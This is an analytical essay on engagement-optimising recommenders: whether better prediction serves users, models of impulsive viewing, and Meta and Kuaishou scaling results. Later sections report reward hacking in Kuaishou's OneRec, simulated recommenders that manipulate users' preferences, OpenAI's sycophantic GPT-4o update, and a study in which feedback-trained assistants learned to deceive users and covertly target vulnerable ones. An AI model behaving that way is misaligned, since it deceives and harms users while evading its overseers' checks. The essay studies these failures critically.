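
The same machinery would also work with a humane objective. Vendrov and Nixon make this point when they warn about dual use, since a control that can turn anger down can also turn it up. The orthogonality thesis would be just as true if every platform ranked posts by how much they helped people, so engagement-based ranking is not evidence for the thesis over its rivals. In practice, a humane objective is harder to implement because wellbeing is harder to measure than likes.

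A recommender is therefore a working example of a system in which skill at prediction can serve very different ends, and its formula makes the thesis easier to imagine. It is weak evidence about superintelligence, because hardly anyone disputes that a system this limited can be skilled without being humane. The dispute is about whether skill and goals would remain separate in a mind that understood ethics and could examine its own objective. A single recommender also cannot support or refute the no-correlation claim. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare many recommenders and see whether the more accurate ones treated their users better.

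### Misaligned compared with what?

Whether today's recommenders serve their users badly is a separate question. Vendrov and Nixon think they do, arguing that the most popular ones maximise things that are easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent, but only weakly correlated with what users care about. They judge recommenders by what people would want to do if they had more information and more time to think.

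Vendrov and Nixon also made a rough estimate of what people lose by using present recommenders instead of better ones. They put the time people spend on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix at 2.4 billion hours a day, or about 100 million years of human time per year. If better recommenders would improve that time by 1%, the loss is equivalent to a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% is an assumption, and they acknowledge in the essay that their numbers are speculative. After Shah objected that the evidence for specific harms was weak, they added a note agreeing, but said that their main argument did not depend on that evidence.

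An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied to Vendrov and Nixon that it was unclear what "aligned" meant or how to measure it. The engineer was certain that people would prefer recommendations from Netflix or YouTube to a random selection, and concluded that the systems were already aligned in this basic sense.

Someone who calls the recommender aligned and someone who calls it misaligned could both be right, because they may be comparing it with different alternatives. Suppose a viewer rates evenings in front of the television from 0 to 10. A random film would earn a 1, browsing without recommendations a 5, the current recommender a 6, and whatever the viewer would have chosen after careful thought a 9. The recommender is 5 points better than a random film and 3 points worse than the considered choice.

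Neither baseline is much use for judging a particular system. Almost any recommender that uses people's viewing history will beat the engineer's baseline of random selection, even one that keeps them watching for longer than they would like. Almost none will match Vendrov and Nixon's baseline, which is what people would choose with unlimited time and information.

Another commenter proposed asking whether users are better off with the recommender than without it. This test is harder to pass than beating chance, and some systems may fail it for some people. The commenter had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the commenter wanted.

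The engineer also argued from Netflix's business model. Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not hours of viewing, so if people pay for what they want, it has a reason to provide it. If recommending the uplifting documentaries people ask for makes more of them cancel, it is hard to say which choice reflects their true preference. The business model is a good reason to expect a subscription service to behave differently from one that sells advertising. But a subscription shows only that someone prefers having Netflix at that price to not having it, not that they prefer its current ranking to a better one nobody has offered them. The incentive also may not reach the ranker. Stray and colleagues observe that subscription services need to keep their customers, but that current recommender designs struggle with long-term outcomes.

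Milli and colleagues compared the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed with the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed, and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. Twitter offered the chronological feed as an option, and it reflects each user's own decisions about whom to follow. However, it is not a neutral baseline, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. It also can't show which tweets people would pick one by one, so Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that participants said they valued most.

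The most informative way to judge an objective may be to compare two feeds that use the same candidates and predictions but different weights. The feeds are then equally competent, so any difference in how users fare comes from what the company chose to reward. A platform could run this comparison as an A/B test, showing one group the insult first and the other the brake guide. It would still have to decide what to measure. If the first group returns more often and the second is happier with the time it spent, the engineer could disagree with Vendrov and Nixon about which feed is aligned.

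## When longer sessions leave users worse off

A person can return to a feed every day and still wish they spent less time on it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can happen even when the company wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The host cannot tell from the amount eaten whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping the host would move the bowl out of reach.

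### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. After each item, it wants another with probability *p*, which they call the content's "moreishness". When it wants another, the user continues without really deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self, which thinks ahead, chooses whether to stay.

The reflective self eventually loses interest. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. An item is worth *v* to it on average while its interest lasts and nothing afterwards. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere, and that time is worth *W*.

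A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, which adds up to an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. Each brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. In the second part, the reflective self wants to leave but has to wait for an item that doesn't hook the impulsive self. The user sees one extra item with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*). Each of these costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives

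Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Utility here means the benefit to the reflective self compared with spending the time elsewhere. If utility would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The table shows four feeds, all with *W* = 1.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | *v* | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
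| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 10/11 | 0.9 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Better content | 0 | 0.95 | 2.05 | 20 | 21 |

In the original feed, the user sees ten items and gains 1 from each. Raising *p* to 0.8 adds four items that the reflective self doesn't want. When *p* reaches 10/11, the user sees ten unwanted items, which cancel the whole benefit. If *p* rises any further, the user quits. A company that watched only session length would see it double and then suddenly drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some very heavy users go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts.

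Sessions on the last feed are as long as those on the third, but for a different reason. The last feed's content is slightly better and holds the reflective self's interest for longer, so the user gains 21 instead of nothing.

### A well-meaning mistake

Suppose the company runs A/B tests of the third and fourth feeds against the original. Both double the average session length, so the company can't use that measure to choose between them. It might be able to tell them apart using surveys or other signals, but not from behaviour within the session.

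The company in this model wants to maximise users' utility but sees only their behaviour, so it relies on revealed preference and assumes that people stay longer because they are getting more out of the platform. The assumption would be right if *p* were always zero and the company were only improving quality. Kleinberg and colleagues add that an altruistic outsider, such as the maker of a browser extension that reorders a feed according to the user's activity, would have the same problem.

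The data may also favour the wrong feed. In the third feed, half the items in an average session are unwanted by the reflective self, yet the logs count them as engagement. Lerman argues that large behavioural datasets disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms trained on them learn what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection.

Making content more moreish can leave users better off, because what hooks the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* = 2 + 0.4*p*, with *q* still 0.9 and *W* still 1. Utility is then 10 + 4*p* − *p*/(1 − *p*). As *p* rises from 0 to 0.5, session length and utility both rise from 10 to 11. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls. At *p* = 0.75, sessions last 13 items and utility is back to 10. Engagement peaks when *p* is about 0.93, with sessions of nearly 24 items and a utility of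 zero.

Mild optimisation for session length therefore helps users, but strong optimisation undoes the gain. This could mislead a careful company that checked its first few changes against users' wellbeing. It would see session length and wellbeing rise together, and might conclude that it could safely rely on session length from then on.

Engagement can rise while utility falls even when the user has no impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable items. A long video series on fixing a bicycle brake, when one short guide would do, would be a case of the second. With *p* = 0, *q* = 0.95 and *v* = 1.3, the user sees 20 items and gains 6, which is less than the original feed provides in ten items.

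They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose *p* never exceeds 0.1, *v* is always within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed for the user has sessions of 10 items. The most engaging feed then reduces the user's utility by at most about 1.2, from roughly 10. Whether engagement is a good proxy depends on what content is available, which the company in the model can't observe directly.

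### Items that differ

The formulas assume that every item is drawn independently from the same pool, so the fifteenth is, on average, as good and as moreish as the first. Real feeds often start with the items they rank highest and adjust after each reaction. Kleinberg and colleagues defend the assumption for sessions that use up only a small part of the available content, and leave feeds that adapt during a session to future work.

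An alternative version of the model drops the assumption that interest ends all at once and makes each item worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 90%, the first item is worth 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give sessions of 7 items and a utility of about 3.4 at *p* = 0. At *p* = 0.9, the user plans to leave at the first chance after the first item, but sessions still average 10 items and utility falls to about 0.5. Longer sessions can therefore still leave users worse off, although session length no longer rises smoothly with *p*, because it drops each time the user decides to leave one item sooner.

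*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models users choosing between items that differ in "enrichment", their real value to the user, and "temptation", their immediate appeal. The user picks the available option with the highest weighted average of the two. The example below uses invented scores, with a weight of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted score |
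|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary on the platform | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Talent-show clip on the platform | 3 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Studying for an exam | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |

If the user's alternative is the other app, a user who is recommended only the documentary leaves to scroll. The clip keeps them and gives them 3 instead of 1. If the alternative is studying, the documentary distracts the user from something better, so it is best to recommend nothing. Anwar and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* that one of them ordered from Netflix and returned unwatched four months later. That person finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

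This model suits YouTube or Netflix better than a feed of short posts, where seeing a recommendation is almost the same as consuming it. The two-selves problem doesn't depend on identical items, since a tempting clip can replace a better film without making the session longer. A wider choice doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, every thumbnail is another chance to tempt the impulsive self. If each of five thumbnails independently has a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is 67%.

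A more basic objection is that the reflective self may not be the best judge. Someone who meant to watch a lecture and watched a comedian instead might be glad of it. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, but this is a choice about which self's interests count, and it can't be derived from their model. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether enrichment means satisfying stated preferences, long-term benefit or something else.

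### Leaving as a limit on harm

In the two-selves model, a feed can't leave the user worse off on average than if they had never opened it, because a user who expects negative utility stays away. "Worse off" therefore means worse off than with a better feed. A defender of engagement-based ranking could reasonably say that billions of people keep coming back, so they must be getting something from it.

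In the moreish and mixed examples, the most engaging feed leaves the user with exactly zero net benefit. The threat that users will leave stops the company from doing net harm, but it doesn't secure any of the benefit that a better feed would have provided.

The limit also requires users to have an accurate idea of what a visit is worth, though they don't need to know *p* and *q*. Suppose the original feed's *p* has risen to 0.95 while the user still believes it is 0.8. The user expects a gain of 6 and opens the app, but sessions now average 29 items and utility is −9. Experience should eventually correct this mistake, unless the feed keeps changing or the user has formed a habit (the model leaves out habits). Sometimes, as when a friend sends a video from the platform, the user may start watching without the reflective self ever having chosen to visit.

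*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models an app whose most profitable content may not be what users enjoy most. Good experiences raise users' satisfaction, which makes them more likely to stay. Users who have left can come back, but friction makes this less likely. For example, at a level of satisfaction that gives a current user a 60% chance of staying, friction of 0.5 gives a user who has left a 30% chance of returning. The app earns nothing from users while they are away, and it can't win them back with better content because they don't see it.

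Calvano and colleagues show that more friction in bringing back lost users lowers an app's revenue but can lead it to treat users better. When lost users rarely return, a company that plans far enough ahead has reason to give up some immediate revenue to keep its users satisfied. It has less reason to do so if it can easily bring people back with notifications.

### Products people use but wish did not exist

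The argument from exit also assumes that the value of the alternative, *W*, is fixed. On a social network, that value depends on what other people do. A student whose friends arrange their evenings on an app is worse off without it than she would be if nobody had it.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) explains how people can freely choose a product that makes them worse off. Suppose a student's wellbeing is 0 if nobody uses an app, −10 if everyone does, and −30 if everyone except the student does. If everyone else is using the app, joining raises the student's wellbeing by 20, so the student joins, but they would be 10 better off if the app did not exist. This can happen even to fully rational people who don't act on impulse.

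Bursztyn and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with more than 1,000 US college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, first alone and then if the other participating students at their university had been asked to do so too. Finally, they asked users to choose whether all the participating students, including themselves, should deactivate. Students could give up money they would otherwise have received to make this happen.

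| Average answer or share of users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others were asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share willing to pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The first row shows the usual measure of a product's value, and by that measure both platforms look beneficial. The third row reverses the conclusion on average, though not for everyone. The median Instagram user would have had to be paid $10 to agree that everyone should quit. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked about navigation apps, users placed a large value on keeping them for everyone, so the result for social media is probably not just a quirk of the method or a general dislike of technology.

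The study may also understate how much users value the platforms, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may value them more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The joint deactivation also never took place, because it required recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram experiment gave it a 45% chance on average, and those who thought it more likely were no more favourable to the platform.

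This evidence counts against the claim that people wouldn't use a product that was bad for them, but it is about whole platforms, not how they rank content. An app with a purely chronological feed could catch a student in the same trap. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out, not an inability to stop scrolling.

The two problems can still make each other worse. With *q* = 0.9 and *v* = 2, a session is worth 20 before counting the user's time. When *W* = 1, the user will tolerate up to 20 items on average before quitting. If the app's popularity lowers *W* to 0.5, the limit rises to 40. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues warn that a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. A ranker that maximises engagement could then keep users in longer sessions, even if it had no influence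 over *W*.

### What it takes to steer a feed

A user who doesn't want to leave can try to teach the recommender what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how far ahead a user has to look for this to be worthwhile. In its model, the user's reflective self decides whether to start an item, their impulsive self decides how long to continue, and the algorithm maximises engagement after learning how different kinds of users behave.

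In one of Shirali's examples, a user wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose the singer keeps the user listening for 20 songs and calm music for 10. A service that maximizes session length will play the singer unless the user refuses more than half the time. But the user would rather hear the singer than nothing. If a session of calm music is worth 10 to the user and a session of the singer is worth 8, refusing once means giving up 8 now to gain an extra 2 in each later session.

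When the algorithm would otherwise favour the tempting item, Shirali finds that refusing is worthwhile only if the user's planning horizon is longer than

*r*(*b*) / (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))

where *r*(*b*) is the reward from the item the user really wants and *r*(*a*) is the reward from the tempting one. In the example this is 10/(10 − 8), or 5 sessions. If the singer were worth 9, it would be 10 sessions, because each later session would bring a smaller gain. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time. Shirali describes such users as aligned to the algorithm's objective, even though in the model the users commit to their strategies first and the algorithm responds.

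Other users can make it easier or harder to steer recommendations. The service starts from a guess based on all its users, so someone who wants calm music has a harder time if most listeners want the singer. Users can also steer together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a group who agree to give positive ratings to some items when their truthful ratings would not be positive. A platform that values total ratings gains from this, so it has little reason to resist. But the method works by adding engagement, so it is not much help to people who want to spend less time on the platform.

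Adding a button can reduce the burden on individuals. Shirali considers one that takes a little effort to use and brings the user no direct benefit, such as an extra click to show disinterest. The effort makes the signal informative, and the user no longer has to communicate through refusals alone. If the effort of clicking is equivalent to 1 in the music example, the required horizon falls from 5 sessions to 3.5.

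These figures probably understate how hard it is to steer a real feed. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows the users' strategies. The model leaves out the creators who compete for attention, and it gives the reflective self full control over whether to start an item. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self often makes that decision first, so the user may have few chances to refuse.

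## What changes as recommenders become more capable

Competence here means how accurately a recommender predicts what people will do and how much engagement it adds in A/B tests. Companies measure both, and both have risen since 2024. If greater competence brought more humane goals, recommenders would be a good place to see it.

### Growth since 2024

For about a decade, the large platforms' ranking models relied on thousands of inputs, many of them designed by hand, such as how often someone had clicked on posts about a topic. More computing power eventually stopped improving these models. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta got past this limit. Its model treats a user's history as a sequence of items and actions (a video, a like, another video, a skip) and predicts what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word.

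In live A/B tests, the new ranking model raised Meta's main engagement measure by 12.4% and its main consumption measure by 4.4%. The system it beat was the product of several years' work by hundreds of people. Accuracy also rose steadily with computing power. One test counts how often an item that the user goes on to engage with is among the model's 100 best guesses. The fitted curve is

Hit rate = 0.15 + 0.0195 × ln *C*

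where *C* is the amount of training computation per day, in units of a million billion operations. Every tenfold increase in *C* adds about 4.5 percentage points, so the hit rate goes from 28.5% at *C* = 1,000 to 37.5% at *C* = 100,000. Better prediction also pays. Zhai and colleagues regard a drop of 0.001 in their measure of ranking error as significant, because it generally improves Meta's headline metrics by about 0.5%.

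*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a system from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou in which a single model generates recommendations directly, replacing the usual stages of search and ranking. The model first learns to imitate past recommendations and then improves through reinforcement learning. For a sample of users, it proposes 512 videos each, a second model scores them, and training makes the first model more likely to propose the videos with above-average scores again.

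Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of the traffic in two feeds with 400 million daily users. The better of two versions increased time in the app by 0.54% on the main service and 1.24% on a lighter one. Kuaishou treats even a 0.1% gain as statistically significant. Gains also accumulate, so twenty releases that each added 0.5% would together add about 10%.

Meta has also told investors that better recommendations increase the time people spend on its apps. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, credited them with a 5% increase in time spent on Facebook and 6% on Instagram that quarter, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). Three months later, Meta (2025) credited its recommenders with a further 5% increase on Facebook and a 10% increase on Threads, and said that video time on Instagram had risen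 more than 30% in a year. By July 2026, Meta (2026) was reporting double-digit annual growth in time spent on Instagram, which it attributed largely to better recommendations. It had also just released its biggest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, and this change increased sessions by 0.15%.

Meta's figures are weaker evidence than the published A/B tests, because companies choose what to tell investors and annual growth can have other causes. Together, the figures and the tests leave little doubt that recommenders have become better at holding attention.

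### What the gains leave out

The main results from Zhai and colleagues and from Kuaishou include no measure of wellbeing. Meta presented its 2026 gains in terms of sessions, time spent, reshares and retention. TikTok also judged X-Rec by engagement in its report on the model. YouTube is a partial exception. Its engineering executive Cristos Goodrow wrote in 2021 that YouTube surveys viewers about their satisfaction with videos they have watched and trains a model to predict their answers, but satisfaction with a video is not the same as wellbeing.

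A paper about a new architecture might not report everything a company knows about its users. But we can't tell from the growth figures alone whether people are better off. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, described reshares and time spent as "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". They may be, but in the two-selves model, a feed can also lengthen sessions by becoming harder to put down.

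Part of the objective in Kuaishou's recommender has become harder to inspect. The older system combined predicted clicks, likes, comments and watch time using weights that engineers had tuned by hand. In OneRec, a neural network learns how to combine them for each user. Engineers still decide which reactions count, but they can no longer look up how much a comment counts relative to a minute of viewing.

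The OneRec team also found that its model could raise its score without a matching gain in what the score was supposed to represent. The score in these tests was the predicted probability that the user would view a video, and it served as the model's reward. The team compared two ways of generating the practice recommendations. The table's last two columns show the change from Kuaishou's older system.

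| Source of practice recommendations | Reward | Watch time | Time in app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed earlier version of the model | 0.2262 | +5.35% | +1.51% |
| The model as it improves | 0.2389 | +6.19% | +1.56% |

The second method raised the reward by 5.6% but barely changed time in the app. *OneRec Technical Report* attributes this to a poorly defined reward, which led to "slight reward hacking". Predicted viewing is a proxy for time in the app, which is itself a proxy for the app's value to users. Kuaishou could see the first proxy failing because it measures time in the app, but it would need some measure of value to users to tell if the second failed.

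Another problem was content farms, accounts that mostly repost and clip existing videos of uneven quality. OneRec beat the older system on several business metrics, but without extra filtering it also showed significantly more content-farm videos. Engineers then reduced the reward for these videos whenever their share exceeded a target. Exposure to them fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

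This is one company's experience, and its stated concern was the health of the platform, not the wellbeing of viewers. Still, a more capable recommender gave people more of what its builders considered undesirable, and the engineers had to fix this by changing the reward rather than by further improving prediction.

### Lerman's argument

Lerman argues that we should expect results like this because, if an objective is misaligned with what people value, better predictions do not reduce the misalignment and "may accelerate it".

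An invented example shows when this would be true. Suppose a feed can show one of three videos.

| Video | Minutes watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| How to fix a bicycle brake | 6 | 4 |
| Celebrity gossip | 8 | 1 |
| Two strangers insulting each other | 10 | −3 |

A recommender that cannot predict anything picks at random, so on average the user watches for 8 minutes and gains about 0.7. One that predicts perfectly and maximises minutes always picks the insults, so the user watches for 10 minutes and loses 3. But if people watched the brake video for 10 minutes and the insults for 6, the same recommender would always pick the brake video, and the user would gain 4. With this goal, better prediction moves the feed towards whatever people watch longest, so its effect on users depends on whether those videos are good for them.

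Lerman gives three reasons to expect the unwelcome case. The first is that behavioural data is biased towards fast, emotional reactions. These reactions are also easier to predict than considered choices because they vary less from person to person, especially when people have too much information to deal with. A longer history of such reactions therefore gives the system more of the wrong signal.

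Lerman's second mechanism is feedback. The algorithm trains on what people do, and what it then shows them affects what they do next. She cites MusicLab, an experiment that ranked songs by unknown artists according to how often earlier participants had downloaded them. Early downloads brought a song more attention and so more downloads. A few songs came to dominate, and different songs became popular when the experimenters repeated the experiment.

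Lerman says that quality poorly predicted popularity in MusicLab. The original paper by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) reports a slightly stronger link, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. More importantly, MusicLab's ranking made no predictions about individuals, so the experiment supports the claim that feedback distorts what people see, but not that better prediction makes the distortion worse. A model that could recognise a good song after a few plays might even reduce the effect of early luck.

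The third mechanism is collective. If a feed rewards anger at opponents, people learn to post more of it, and everyone else may come to think such anger is normal. Lerman describes a similar process with body image. Teenagers pay attention to people they admire, so idealised bodies attract engagement and the feed shows more of them. Repeated comparison then makes some teenagers more dissatisfied with their own bodies, which is a known risk factor for depression and eating disorders.

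Lerman's paper is a theoretical argument with no new experiment, and it acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes poor mental health. The first mechanism seems the strongest, because it applies to any system that learns mainly from reactions. The other two are plausible, but MusicLab and the body-image story don't show how much worse the effects get when a recommender improves.

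### The case for stronger models

There is also reason to expect stronger models to treat people better, even if they optimize only for engagement, because some bad recommendations reduce engagement. For example, a weak predictor might mistakenly show someone a gory video that makes them close the app in disgust, while a better one would leave it out.

Newer models can also analyse the content they recommend. In 2024 this helped little on its own. Zhai and colleagues found that a model with only content features had an 11.6% hit rate on the 100-guess test, compared with 36.9% for the full model, which also learned from users' actions. By July 2026, Meta was running every public Reel and feed post on Instagram through a large language model that analyses qualities such as topic and tone. Zuckerberg said such models understand more deeply people's interests and their goals when they open the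 app. A system like this might distinguish a repair guide from an argument before anyone had reacted to either.

A more capable recommender can also take requests. Instagram's "Your Algo" page lets people describe in ordinary words what they want to see, and Facebook has a similar feature called "Shape Your Feed". Li reported early retention of over 80% among people who used the feature. That is an encouraging sign of demand, but people who seek out such a feature are probably not typical users, and retention doesn't measure how closely their feeds followed their requests.

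Zhai and colleagues also suggest that models with access to long histories may be able to connect a recommendation today with how the user fares much later. They hope this will reduce clickbait and fake news and bring platforms' incentives closer to users' values, but they present it as a possible broader impact and do not test it.

These are good reasons to think a capable recommender *could* serve people well, but not that it would do so if its objective stayed the same. A model that infers that someone wants to go to bed could suggest stopping or find the one video that would keep that person up. The most persuasive version of the optimistic case is that stronger models make humane objectives easier to implement. If a language model can judge whether a video teaches anything, engineers can add that judgement to the score, and it becomes harder to defend counting only minutes on the grounds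 that nothing else can be measured.

Greater capability will also change what there is to recommend. Zuckerberg expects Meta's image and video generators to add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content". In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the harm from maximising engagement depends on what content is available. A generator that could test endless variations on each person might produce better videos for them than any human creator would, but it might also produce videos that are harder to stop watching.

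### When it pays to change the user

So far we have assumed that the user's tastes are fixed and the recommender only has to learn them. A system rewarded for clicks over a long period can also change those tastes.

Suppose a feed shows one post a day. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on a post from a varied mix and a 40% chance of clicking on an angry political post. Each angry post the user sees raises the chance of a click on the next one by 5 percentage points, up to 90%. A recommender that maximizes only today's clicks chooses from the varied mix every day and averages 15 clicks over 30 days.

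A recommender that maximises total clicks over 30 days does better by starting with angry posts. Its expected clicks are lower than its rival's on the first two days, but its expected total catches up by the fifth day and reaches about 24 by the end of the month. Nobody told it to make the user angrier, but it is rewarded for total clicks, and the later gains outweigh the early losses. Anyone who looked at the logs at the end of the month would see a user who likes angry posts.

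In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell popularised the argument that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks will learn to change users' preferences to make them more predictable. The algorithm can then reliably supply items they will click on. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm may push users towards extremes.

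The claim assumes that the recommender's training gives it credit for later clicks, as in the 30-day example, or selects for them in some other way. It also assumes that what people see changes them in ways that lead to more clicks. Making users more predictable is not enough, since a user can predictably never click. Russell presents the claim as a consequence of how such systems work and does not report an experiment.

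### Simulated users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a short-sighted system could also learn to change its users. They simulated a recommender that learned only to predict which article each user would click on. The articles it showed users affected their later interests and how likely they were to return.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which several copies of the recommender run side by side and the best performers regularly replace the worst. Prediction accuracy improved faster with this step, but users' interests also drifted further. Some copies had happened, without planning ahead, to make their users easier to predict. This made those copies look more accurate, so the selection step kept them. The researchers proposed moving the copies between groups of users so that none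 would benefit from the changes it had caused. This reduced the problem in simpler tests.

The result matters because companies also select among versions of their recommenders. If an A/B test keeps each version with the same users for weeks, a version can win by changing its users in ways that improve its results. Regularly reassigning users among the versions would remove this advantage, but it would also hide real long-term benefits, such as gradually helping people discover music they love.

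*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied recommenders that plan ahead. Simulated users chose from a list of items, and their tastes shifted depending on what they expected the system to offer. A recommender that learned to maximise long-term engagement moved these users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how preferences change, which let them estimate how a new recommender would affect users' preferences before its release. They penalised the recommender for causing shifts that weren't "safe", where safe shifts could be, for example, those close to how tastes would have developed without the system's interference. The penalised version avoided most of the manipulation and still produced plenty of engagement.

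Someone has to decide which shifts in people's preferences are safe, and the way preferences would develop without the recommender isn't always best. A person drifting towards despair might be better off with some interference. People also often welcome changes in their tastes, as when a jazz recommendation leads to a lifelong interest. A general penalty on change would treat that interest the same as the effect of a feed that makes people angrier.

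In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) simulated a feed of political posts. Their recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action by trial and error. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, then show them posts that suited their new views, which they clicked more reliably. They call this user tampering, and argue that existing methods for stopping an AI from interfering with its own reward do not prevent it.

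All three studies are simulations in which researchers wrote the rules for how users change. They show that ordinary learning methods can find strategies that exploit changeable users, in one case without any instruction to look ahead. They can't show how changeable real people are, or whether a recommender with billions of noisy records would find the same strategies. In the 30-day example, reducing the effect of each angry post from 5 percentage points to 0.5 would make the varied mix the better choice over the whole month.

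### What is known about deployed systems

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) presents a recommender that ran on YouTube. Its training gave each recommendation credit for the immediate response and for some of the later engagement. This creates the kind of incentive Russell describes, although the paper did not investigate whether viewers' preferences changed.

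OneRec also uses reinforcement learning, but its reward model scores one video at a time for one user, so training doesn't reward OneRec for making that user easier to please next month. Kuaishou looks further ahead when it decides what to release, because its tests track a seven-day retention measure as well as time in the app. This resembles the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, but a one-week test gives a version little time to benefit from changing users.

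There seems to be no published experiment showing that a deployed recommender has learned to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Such an experiment would be difficult because a platform would have to randomly assign people to recommenders with short and long horizons, then measure their tastes outside the feed. Studies of what feeds show to different people can't establish whether the recommender changed their preferences. For example, Lerman cites evidence that short-video apps recommend more dieting and body-image content to users at risk of eating disorders, but the apps could have created that interest, strengthened it or merely detected it. Even without changing anyone's preferences, a recommender could do serious harm by detecting such an interest and supplying more of that content.

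### Assistants that learn from approval

Chat assistants give people answers instead of a list of posts, but developers can train them on a similar signal. ChatGPT users can rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are closer to a stated preference than watch time is, but they are still a proxy.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it strikingly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

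OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Routine evaluations looked good, and users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't test for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the positive results, and it decided to release the update.

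This is better evidence than a simulation because it involved a real product and its developer's own account of the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is less clear how much the ratings contributed. The case does show that an A/B test can favour a model that its own developer soon judges bad for users.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of feedback by training assistants to earn good ratings from users played by language models. The settings included therapy-style conversations, requests for advice and help with bookings. The assistants reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. For example, an assistant might tell a user that a failed booking had gone through. Another encouraged a recovering addict to take drugs to get through a hard week at work.

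In some experiments, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation. The assistants learned to recognise these users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. A developer who checked conversations with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of seeing none of the vulnerable ones, and would probably see only about two. The assistants' skill at telling users apart made the harm more targeted and harder to find, and a recommender's ability to personalise a feed can do the same.

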